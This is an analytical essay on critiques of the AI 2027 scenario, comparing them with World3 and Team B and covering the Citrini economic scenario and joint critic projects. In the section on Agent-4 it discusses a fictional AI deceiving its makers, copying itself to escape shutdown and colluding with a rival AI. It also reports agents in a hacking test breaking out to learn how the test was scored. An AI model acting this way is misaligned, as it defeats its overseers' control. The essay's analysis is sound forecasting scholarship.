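Philip also thought the authors underestimated how angry people would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. The authors had predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, and they refused to raise the figure. They argued that people can worry about something without ranking it first. Climate change had scored just 1% the month before. Harms leaned toward the opposite view, expecting most people to find clever excuses for not taking AI seriously.

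The poll has since shown less concern than the authors predicted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes public attention to AI as their biggest error, because the survey they chose shows no increase. They still think people pay much more attention to AI than a year ago, and wonder whether they picked the wrong measure. They quite likely did, but they chose it themselves, and they had relied on the poll's insensitivity to answer Philip. His claim was about anger, and a question about the single most important problem can't settle it.

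### Why does the AI let people catch it?

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers discover that an AI called Agent-4 is working against them. The company locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and later shuts Agent-4 down. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 allows this. It knows the techniques that researchers use to detect dishonest AI, and its cybersecurity work might let it read their discussions.

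Kokotajlo called Dai's objection a good one. "I had considered it before and decided against changing the story," he wrote, because he could think of several ways the story might make sense. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at company politics. The committee might make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it. Trying to escape earlier would have been extremely risky. And if Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, the story would lead to the "race" ending, so readers could take Dai's point as an objection only to the "slowdown" ending.

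That last answer is a major concession, since humanity survives only in the slowdown ending. The first answer is also hard to reconcile with the defence against Newman. Greenblatt and Lifland expected an AI that surpasses all human researchers to be good at nearly everything else, because the skills carry over. If they are right, Agent-4 should be good at politics too. Kokotajlo needed only a plausible way for the plot to work, so he didn't strictly contradict them, but a reader who accepts their argument should find the slowdown ending less likely.

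Harms pushed the objection further. AI 2027 says that Agent-4 doesn't try to escape its data centre and asks why it would. Harms answered that Agent-4 will have read AI 2027 and will know that a committee may shut it down. He expected it to copy itself elsewhere and prepare for a possible shutdown.

An incident in July 2026 makes a passive Agent-4 harder to believe in. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored, not to avoid being shut down. They were much less capable than Agent-4 is supposed to be and had a much weaker reason to break out. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, which supports Kokotajlo's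 point about the risk of escaping.

### Wouldn't defences improve too?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 response that AI 2027 gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The story includes extraordinary medical advances before the AI releases its bioweapon. Buterin thought that a world with such technology could also filter its air, detect new diseases quickly and write far more secure software. He added that people could use their own AI systems to protect themselves from manipulation.

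The authors could accept some criticisms of the story without changing their conclusion. For example, Harms thought a superintelligence wouldn't need the bioweapon, because it could gradually replace people or kill them with ordinary robots. Kokotajlo agreed that these alternatives were also plausible.

The authors responded similarly when Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, the hosts of the podcast *Risky Business*, debated whether AI could manipulate people effectively. Silver pointed out that good poker players can avoid being manipulated. Konnikova replied that this is easier in poker than in real life, because poker players know their opponents are trying to beat them. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they expected AI to be good at manipulation, but that their overall forecast didn't depend on it. Better air filters or more sceptical voters would block particular routes to disaster, but the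 authors believe there are others.

Buterin's broader point is harder to dismiss because it concerns the balance of power, not just one weapon. But his defences only help if someone other than the hostile AI controls them. If that AI designs the air filters and checks the software, people have no independent protection. His argument is strongest if there are several AI systems of similar strength with different owners, which looks more likely now that the authors have lowered their estimate of the leading company's advantage. It is much weaker if one company pulls far ahead during the intelligence explosion, which they still consider possible.

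### Assumptions that all lean the same way

In the exchange published as *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a blogger who goes by SE Gyges accused the authors of absorbing OpenAI's view of the world. Kokotajlo spent years at OpenAI, surrounded by its information and priorities, and Gyges argues that quitting over safety doesn't remove their influence. Gyges also argues that when a question could go either way, such as whether test scores reflect useful ability, the authors choose the answer that would be worth most to OpenAI. Gyges does not claim that anyone paid them.

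Many of the replies came from readers. One who had known Kokotajlo before he joined OpenAI said that Kokotajlo already held broadly similar views then. Kokotajlo had also been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to keep his freedom to criticise the company. Another reader, S.K., pointed out that Gyges had misread the 50% figure in AI 2027. Gyges had offered to bet that OpenAI's coding assistants would not make its research 50% faster than its competitors', but the figure compares OpenBrain's research speed with what it would be without AI.

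An assumption can be true whatever its source, so the charge can't refute the story. It does identify a risk in how the authors combined their guesses. Among ten unrelated guesses, some will probably be too fast and others too slow, so the errors partly cancel out, but if one outlook shaped all ten, the errors can add up. To test for this, a critic would have to examine the assumptions individually, as Newman and Harms did.

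Oscar Davies, another blogger, checked the citations in AI 2027. In the scenario, AI systems have become good at judging subjective work by early 2027, which lets them improve at many tasks besides maths and coding. AI 2027 says that self-improvement for general intelligence had seen "minor successes before", and links to an earlier paper on a method called iterated amplification. Davies found that the paper's researchers had tested the method on only five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The researchers said explicitly that they were leaving messy, real-world tasks to future work.

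Davies was right that the paper is weak support for that sentence. None of AI 2027's authors replied beneath his post. One commenter suggested that they meant the paper as an early example of what might exist by 2027. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't match the sentence's wording. Davies also claimed that the authors make such mistakes in "every relevant instance", but one example can't establish that.

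At the end of his exchange with the authors, Newman said that one of his two main remaining doubts was about progress on messy tasks, where success is hard to check. Lifland had argued that coding would not be much easier to automate than other work, because months-long coding projects also have many intermediate steps that are hard to check. If so, a true superhuman coder would already have to be good at messy tasks. Newman took this to mean that such a coder would be close to general human-level AI, and might be harder to build than the authors' benchmarks suggest.

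### Could the story encourage the race it describes?

Saffron Huang, an AI researcher, worried that a detailed and frightening forecast could make its own outcome more likely. Influential readers who conclude that a race with China is inevitable may decide to speed up AI development.

In a footnote to the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues had already written that some people mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and added, "We emphatically are not doing this". But Huang's objection concerns the effect on readers, and a story can have an effect that its authors don't want.

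Harms defended AI 2027 more fully. He agreed that people shouldn't assume they have to race or that binding agreements are impossible. But he thought forecasters should tell the truth, and the race ending seemed far more realistic to him than the slowdown. He also argued that people can only abandon a bad strategy together if they all understand why it is bad, and that AI 2027 helps spread that understanding.

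At least one powerful reader did think in terms of a race. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, Vice President Vance mentioned having read the scenario and said he worried about AI. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He may well have believed that before reading AI 2027, so the interview isn't evidence that the story influenced him, but it does show that a reader can take the danger seriously and still find a reason to continue development.

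The authors have since put much more effort into describing alternatives. In August 2026, AI Futures Project followed AI 2040: Plan A with proposals for slowing American AI development, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. They had mentioned possible policy work within weeks of launching AI 2027, so this work is not clearly a response to Huang, but it does give readers something to support other than a faster race.

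### How the authors graded their own predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the grading of AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the story. A score of 1 means that progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. These are some of the results:

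| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They then used the overall score, 0.65, to adjust the dates. In the story, full automation of coding comes about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the period between the two from 2027 to late 2027 through mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for that moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

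They got the headline figure of 58–66% by grouping the predictions into categories before averaging the scores. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They used categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought would otherwise count for too much. This is a sensible reason, and they chose the less flattering result and published both, but they made the choice after seeing the data.

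They also had to decide which prediction to grade. Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph they had shown readers. A strict outside examiner might have insisted on using the published graph.

The speed-up that AI gives to AI research is the most important quantity in the story and the hardest to grade. Nobody can observe it directly, so the authors compared their current estimate with their earlier one. Newman noted that progress on this measure scored only 17%, far below the headline figure. The authors replied that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Kokotajlo said the speed-up had since grown at about the rate they expected, but from a lower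 starting point. That explanation is fair, but it means they misjudged how useful AI was to researchers when they were writing.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall estimate to 70–90% of the story's pace. Some of the increase may come from changes in method. The authors dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 test scores, including the poor result on SWE-bench. They also began to grade the research speed-up from public AI models separately from the speed-up inside companies. The new range is probably a better guide to where things stood in August, but the difference between it and the earlier estimate doesn't measure how much progress accelerated.

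*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review of the mid-2025 predictions, put reality only about a month behind the story, which is more favorable than the AI 2027 authors' own assessment. The authors' grading also gives credit for some easy predictions. They admit that one passage they counted as correct, about how companies train AI to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

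Another reader pointed out that AI 2027 contains two stories. In the first, which runs until early 2027, AI gradually improves and companies earn more from it. In the second, AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Someone who rejects the second story could have made most of the same predictions for 2025, so even if they had all come true, they would have been little evidence for that story. Newman, Leicht and Dai mainly disputed the second story, and almost none of its events are due before 2027.

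## What does a rival team's version show?

Critics can find out which assumptions the later part of AI 2027 depends on by writing a rival version that changes one or more named assumptions and works through the consequences again. The changed assumptions mattered less than they seemed to if the ending stays the same. If it changes, the ending depends on at least one of them, but the critic still has to show that the new assumptions are more believable than the old ones.

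A critic who writes a story decides what happens next and may steer towards a preferred ending without noticing, whereas changing a number in a computer model and running it again can produce a result nobody expected.

### How a team at Sussex rebuilt "The Limits to Growth"

In March 1972 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, a popular book about World3, a computer model that links population, industry, food, pollution and the world's stock of non-renewable resources, such as metals and oil. As *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* recounts, the team concluded that growth would hit its limits within a hundred years if it continued unchanged. In the main run, scarcity forces industry to put more and more of its capital into extracting resources, until it can't replace its worn-out machinery. Industrial output collapses,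 and food and population follow.

Many economists dismissed the book without examining the model. One called it "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense", according to *The Limits to Growth*, a later history with the same title. Several others summed it up in the New York Times as "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

The MIT team had already tried some changes. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, describes a run in which they doubled the world's resources and assumed that recycling cut demand for them to a quarter. Pollution caused the collapse instead. When they added pollution controls, food production fell. A reader could easily conclude that no technology would help.

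In *Models of doom* (1973), Cole and colleagues at Sussex University's Science Policy Research Unit went through World3 one part at a time and reran it with different assumptions. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* calls their book the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*.

The Sussex team's most important change was to let technology improve steadily. In their version, people got a little better every year at finding and recycling resources and at controlling pollution, whereas the MIT team had mostly tested one-off gains, such as a doubling of resources. Enough steady progress postponed the collapse indefinitely in the model. The Sussex team concluded that the projections were very sensitive to a few assumptions, and that MIT's choices had been too pessimistic.

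A much simpler calculation than World3 shows why this change matters so much. Suppose that a resource would last S years at today's rate of use, but use grows by a fraction g each year. It then runs out after about

ln(1 + gS) / g

years. With a 250-year supply and 3% growth, the results are:

| Assumption | Time until the resource runs out |
|---|---|
| Today's stock | 71 years |
| Twice the stock | 92 years |
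| Twice the stock, and recycling cuts demand to a quarter | 137 years |
| Today's stock, but each unit of output needs 3.5% less every year | never |

The one-off gains in the third row stretch the supply eightfold but don't double how long it lasts, because growth quickly uses up the extra. In the last row, efficiency improves slightly faster than the economy grows, so total use shrinks by about 0.5% a year. All future use then adds up to about 200 years' worth at today's rate, which is less than the stock.

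### What the MIT team answered

The Sussex team printed a reply by the MIT team in the same volume. The MIT team identified five main areas of disagreement and complained that their critics applied "micro reasoning to macro problems". They also objected that the Sussex team had offered no alternative model of how growth and resources interact, and had not said which technical and social changes would allow growth to continue.

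This objection was reasonable, because a rate of progress typed into a model doesn't explain who makes the discoveries, what they cost or whether they arrive in time. But the MIT team also needed to justify its own choice to assume one-off gains. Christopher Freeman, one of the Sussex editors, called the original result in *The Limits to Growth* "Malthus in, Malthus out", after the economist who predicted that population would outgrow food. Decades later, the MIT team published a run of World3 without effective limits and named it "Infinity In, Infinity Out".

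By then, both sides could see that the ending depended on whether technology keeps improving fast enough and cheaply enough. The rerun turned a quarrel about doom into a question people could study, though it couldn't settle the answer. The MIT team thought part of the dispute came from a deeper disagreement about humanity's place in nature.

Later data have not settled the dispute either. Resilience, a website about sustainability, describes a recent recalibration of World3 to modern data, which still shows overshoot and collapse. But changing the numbers while keeping the model's structure doesn't address an objection to how the model handles technology. Branderhorst (2020) compared several World3 scenarios with real-world data. Two that fitted well were a version with more resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which has a milder decline. Like the two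 stories within AI 2027, these scenarios look similar until the part people disagree about.

### Team B and the danger of choosing the critics

In 1976 the CIA let outside experts write a rival version of its annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The outsiders, known as Team B, saw the same secret evidence as the agency's own analysts, known as Team A. The most influential of Team B's three panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what Soviet leaders wanted.

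The organisers had chosen the panel's members because they were known to see the Soviet threat as more serious than the CIA did. The panel reported that the agency had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. Some of its criticism was fair, such as the complaint that analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But the panel replaced that assumption with one of its own. When it found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. It also expected them to have about 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number.

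A later CIA review found that the agency's own estimates had overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces. On that question, Team A was already too alarmed, and Team B pushed it to be more so. A Senate committee that examined the exercise in 1978 criticised Team B for representing only one segment of opinion.

The CIA could have learned more by also asking a third team of people who thought the threat was exaggerated. If both rival teams had changed the same assumption in opposite directions, officials would have seen how much of the estimate depended on it. The panels on missile accuracy and air defence caused much less controversy, probably because they dealt with narrower technical questions.

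People who commission a rival version of an AI scenario have to choose who writes it. A team of sceptics will probably lengthen the timeline in AI 2027, and a team from an organisation that expects catastrophe will probably rewrite its slowdown ending so that the slowdown fails. Either version may be useful, but the direction of the change is better evidence of who was invited than of how AI will develop.

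### What if several shocks hit at once?

Kokotajlo and colleagues had hoped that readers would write their own alternatives to AI 2027, and within weeks a writer called Yitzi published "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline". In their summary of the story, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power. The intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, is delayed until the next decade. They joked that the story is optimistic only for people who don't want human-level AI soon, since everything else in it is frightening.

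Yitzi changed the assumption that nothing from outside seriously interrupts the AI industry. The authors replied that such an interruption could well happen. They reasoned much as Lifland did about very strange events. If three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, none belongs in the most likely story, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The authors gave this as one reason why their median date was later than their modal date.

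They also pointed out that Yitzi's version includes all the shocks. With three independent shocks, each 30% likely, the chance that all of them happen is only 0.3³, or about 3%.

But these shocks aren't independent. A war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market, and a crash would probably lead to street protests. At the extreme, if the three always happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one falls to 30% and the chance of all three rises to 30%. The true figures are presumably somewhere in between. Yitzi's story is therefore less far-fetched than 3% suggests, and the claim that at least one shock is "more likely than not" holds only if the shocks are weakly linked or there are more than three of them.

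A shock also has to be big enough to delay AI. If each one had only an even chance of causing a delay of a year or more, the chance of such a delay would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, even if the shocks were independent. A war that stopped Taiwan from making chips would be a much larger interruption than the tariffs the authors had dismissed. A reader would need an estimate of how much each event slows the supply of chips and money to use Yitzi's version as evidence about dates.

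The authors conceded that shocks were likely and accounted for them in their forecast dates, but left them out of the story. Yitzi's version challenges the date more than the danger, because it still includes an intelligence explosion.

### What if there are several superhuman AIs?

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a rival version of its own story, "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?" It changes the assumption that Harms had criticised and cuts the leading company's advantage from 3–9 months to one month over two competitors.

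Changing this one number changes what the story is about. In AI 2027, the main question is whether a committee at one company can control one AI. With three companies so close together, several AIs become powerful at almost the same time, and each may have different goals. Because each AI has rivals of similar power, one might expose another that is deceiving its makers, or make a deal with it against them.

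A one-month lead doesn't guarantee a balance of power, though. A writer who shortens the lead still has to explain why the leading company doesn't extend it once the intelligence explosion begins.

The blogger Gatlen raised related doubts in an earlier response to AI 2027. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and finishes within about a month. Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 could be sure of Agent-5's loyalty so soon. He suggests Agent-4 might secretly slow the work down, for the same reason people worry about building an AI they can't control.

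He attaches probabilities to these doubts and labels them as intuition. He gives a 21.3% chance that Agent-4 would be satisfied with its successor after a month and, if it isn't, a 58.2% chance that it delays the project by three months or more. Together these imply a 46% chance of such a delay (0.787 × 0.582). The decimal places aren't meaningful, but the estimates show that he considers this a major problem for the plot.

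Gatlen also questions the deal that Agent-5 makes with DeepCent, China's leading AI project, to build a joint successor with a mixture of their values. The weaker AI would have no good way to check that the stronger one had kept its promise. He considers a simpler deal, in which chance decides which AI gets deleted, and illustrates it with these figures:

| Outcome | If they fight | If they make the deal |
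|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

The deal doubles each AI's chances, so both should want it. But no stronger party exists to make the loser accept deletion. If they can't solve this, they may fight even though both would prefer not to.

His third objection is that the scenario seems inconsistent. If a short lead is enough to leave the other American companies behind, it should leave DeepCent behind too, but DeepCent remains important to the end. A possible answer is that DeepCent has the backing of China's government and army. Gatlen notes that DeepCent might get China to threaten American AI companies or bomb their data centres. But Google and Meta have political influence too, and he expects them to use it to stop the US government from favouring one company.

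Gatlen describes his post as an unorganised collection of ideas and doesn't work out their full consequences, and two of them conflict. He expects Agent-4 to delay its successor, perhaps by months, but he also expects several American companies to stay in the race. If rivals are one month behind and Agent-4 stalls for three, they will catch up. Agent-4 might then hurry despite its doubts, or its makers might replace it with a competitor's model. A critic can list both objections without noticing the conflict, but anyone writing them into a single story would have to decide how to resolve it.

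### The Citrini scenario and its rebuttal

The most widely noticed exchange of this kind concerned the economy. On 22 February 2026, Citrini (2026), a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo to investors from June 2028. Brady (2026) names its co-authors as James Van Geelen, the firm's founder, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

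In the story, AI agents become good enough to replace many office workers. Companies lay off staff and spend part of the savings on more AI, which allows further layoffs. People who lose their jobs spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut costs in the same way. Citrini describes this as a loop with "no natural brake". Software companies then default on their loans, and the losses reach life insurers that hold ordinary households' savings. By June 2028 American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak.

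Share prices fell the next day, and IBM lost about 13%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Investors were also reacting to new American tariffs that week.

Two days after the memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published "The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis", by Frank Flight. He begins with a parody of the memo's opening, but uses current figures: unemployment of 4.28%, and job advertisements for software engineers up 11% in a year. After that he drops the story form and argues conventionally. For AI to cause a lasting fall in demand, he writes, several things would have to be true together:

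- companies adopt AI much faster than they have so far
- AI replaces nearly all human labour
- governments do not respond with spending or transfers
- new investment absorbs very little of the extra profit
- computing power grows without running into limits.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) goes too far in presenting this as a decisive victory. The current figures are weak evidence against a story whose recession starts in 2027. The second condition is also stricter than the story requires, because Citrini's crisis needs 10% unemployment, concentrated among high spenders, not the end of human work. Flight doesn't discuss the loans and insurers that turn the story's recession into a financial crisis.

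He also argues that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so output can't surge while demand collapses. This is a good objection to Citrini's phrase "Ghost GDP", meaning output that never circulates through the real economy. But the accounting rule allows what happens in the story, where spending on data centres keeps growing and real output is falling by mid-2027.

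Flight's point about computing power is stronger, because it identifies a limit on layoffs that Citrini's scenario leaves out. If companies rush to replace people with AI, demand for chips and electricity pushes up the price of AI until replacing people no longer saves money. Citrini's own example provides a test. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI switches to $70 million and $20 million, which cuts its total costs from $105 million to $90 million. If the price of AI doubled, the old and new arrangements would both cost $110 million, so the company would save nothing by laying people off. Citrini assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper, and a rival version could change only that assumption and keep the rest of the scenario.

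A rival version could also change how quickly the government acts. In the story, officials are only starting to consider proposals by mid-2028. Flight expects democracies to respond sooner, and the US Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic aid within weeks in March 2020. But politicians might take longer to agree on what is happening if the layoffs spread gradually and company profits look healthy.

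Both sides are arguing about how much each round of lost wages adds to the next. Suppose each dollar of lost wages leads, through lower spending and further layoffs, to another r dollars of lost wages. If r is below 1, the spiral dies out and the total loss is 1/(1 − r) times the initial loss, so an r of 0.5 makes the total twice the initial loss. The losses keep growing without limit only if r is 1 or more. More expensive AI, government payments and new investment would all lower r. Neither Citrini nor Flight estimates r, so readers can't tell how much they disagree.

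Van Geelen seems to have replied mainly in interviews. According to Spoken Goods, which publishes unofficial podcast summaries, Van Geelen gives the scenario only a 10–15% probability and says AI adoption may not follow the usual slow-then-fast-then-slow pattern, because companies are adding AI to software that people already use. The point about adoption is a direct reply to Flight, who relies on that pattern. If the probability is reported correctly, showing that the crisis is unlikely doesn't refute Van Geelen, who already thinks it is.

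Other writers responded with an opposite scenario. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) reverses Citrini's title and rejects the idea of Ghost GDP in its first heading, "The Ghost That Wasn't There". Such a reply tests Citrini's reasoning only if it keeps the same rapid progress in AI and shows which step in the loop fails. If AI also spreads more slowly in the optimistic version, readers can't tell whether the economy coped with the shock or never had one.

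### When a rewrite only swaps one story for another

The more assumptions a rival version changes, the harder it is to tell which changes affect the outcome. Three changes can be included or left out in eight combinations, and a writer who publishes only the version with all three has shown readers one of them. Readers of Yitzi's story can't tell whether the Taiwan conflict would have been enough without the crash and the protests. A critic with a model can run all eight combinations in minutes, and titotal's six curves show how easily a critic can produce alternative futures. For a story, even one extra version that leaves out the most doubtful change would help.

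Writers can also check how much of the ending is their own invention by giving the same changed assumption to two or three people who disagree about AI and asking each to continue the story separately. If all of them reach a similar ending, the assumption probably accounts for it. If one writes a stable balance between rival AIs and another writes a war, "several companies are close together" isn't enough to determine what happens, and the writers need to find the further assumption on which they differ.

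The MIT and Sussex teams had an advantage because they shared World3's equations. They could agree on what the model did under each assumption and still disagree about which assumption was true. Citrini and Citadel Securities have no shared model, so a reader of both pieces can't tell whether the two would agree about 2028 if they agreed about the price of computing power.

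## Can opponents narrow a dispute by writing together?

Opponents who don't share a model can still agree in advance on what evidence would count. In an adversarial collaboration, they design a test together and publish the results under both sides' names. The AI 2027 team has written an article with two of its best-known critics, and the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has run a more formal exercise on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Neither project brought the opponents' long-term forecasts much closer together, but both clarified where the opponents disagree.

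### Agreeing on the test first

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual form of academic argument, in which one side publishes a critique, the other replies and the first replies again. In 2001 he, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published an alternative procedure:

1. The opponents agree on exactly what they dispute and design a study to test it.
2. Before seeing any results, each side says which results would change its mind, at least a little.
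3. A neutral arbiter records these predictions, keeps the data and settles arguments about the design.
4. Each side can propose a further experiment, because the first is rarely conclusive.
5. Everyone writes up the results together, and the arbiter can publish without a participant who walks out.

Kahneman and Hertwig tried writing together about the conjunction fallacy, which Kahneman had helped to name. Hertwig thought people would stop making the error if researchers asked about frequencies and worded the question clearly. Kahneman expected the error to survive at least one of Hertwig's new wordings, and it did, but they still interpreted the results differently.

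When opponents trade rebuttals instead, each side chooses what to answer. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, set aside titotal's criticism of the research speed-ups. Although titotal had shown one of the authors a draft, the two sides had not agreed on a test, and no arbiter could require an answer.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the research was better, and 27 said they would do it again, some only in the right circumstances. All the projects had been published or were close to publication, so the survey probably makes the method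 look better than it is.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Twelve days after AI 2027 appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published a very different view of the future. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. They expect AI to spread slowly. In a World Bank presentation with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and the later stages in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. He sees a big gap between models and useful products. He and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that more intelligence brings only limited gains in power. For example, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because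 more intelligence wouldn't remove the remaining uncertainty. Since nobody can foresee every way AI might cause harm, they want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies.

### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Thomas Larsen of AI 2027, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini, and Kapoor attended. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of a joint article, and Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it that November.

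*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points of agreement. The first two concern "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Neither side had to give anything up to agree on these points, because they leave open whether strong AGI will arrive that soon. Kokotajlo's side thinks it more likely than not that it will. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think companies can build it in the lab, because it would have to learn from use in the real world.

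Both sides also thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore human experts on all the main tests that companies cite, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar game-like environments. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the test's standard set-up and 99.9% on one using features that OpenAI had designed. These scores are a step towards that outcome, but they don't favour either side because both had allowed for it.

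They also agreed that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, although the AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely". Someone who puts the chance at 45% and someone who puts it at 1% can both say "probably not", but the first has far more reason to prepare. Similarly, nobody in the group would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris, but that doesn't tell readers how likely each of them thinks that outcome is.

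Six of the points concern policy. Both sides want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and neither wants current AI to control critical systems. They also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

The main disagreements remain:

| Question | AI 2027 authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, may hold it back |
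| What do high test scores show? | Some are important evidence that automated research is near | Little about whether AI can do the job |
| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment (getting it to share their aims)? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other controls will help |

Kapoor and colleagues don't report that anyone changed their mind because of the discussions. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, but they attribute this to events and a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their earlier statement that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI improves itself recursively. A guide to their ideas in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle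 ground" with AI 2027 is hard to find, and Kapoor and colleagues don't claim to have found one in the joint article.

By Kahneman's standards, the article is a joint statement and not a full adversarial collaboration. It contains no test and doesn't say what each side would accept as evidence against its own view. A commenter asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would move each side most. The authors had said they were working together on measures to distinguish their two futures. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of where experts disagree about the effects of automating AI research, which is a closely related question.

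### Eight weeks of structured argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more formal version in April and May 2023, two years before AI 2027. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics came from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, and two were experts in a relevant field. The organisers chose concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

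The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds). The sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small movement had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

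The two groups and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows some of them, with each group's medians. The last two columns give the chance of catastrophe if the answer is yes and if it is no.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk: yes / no | Sceptics' risk: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
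| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
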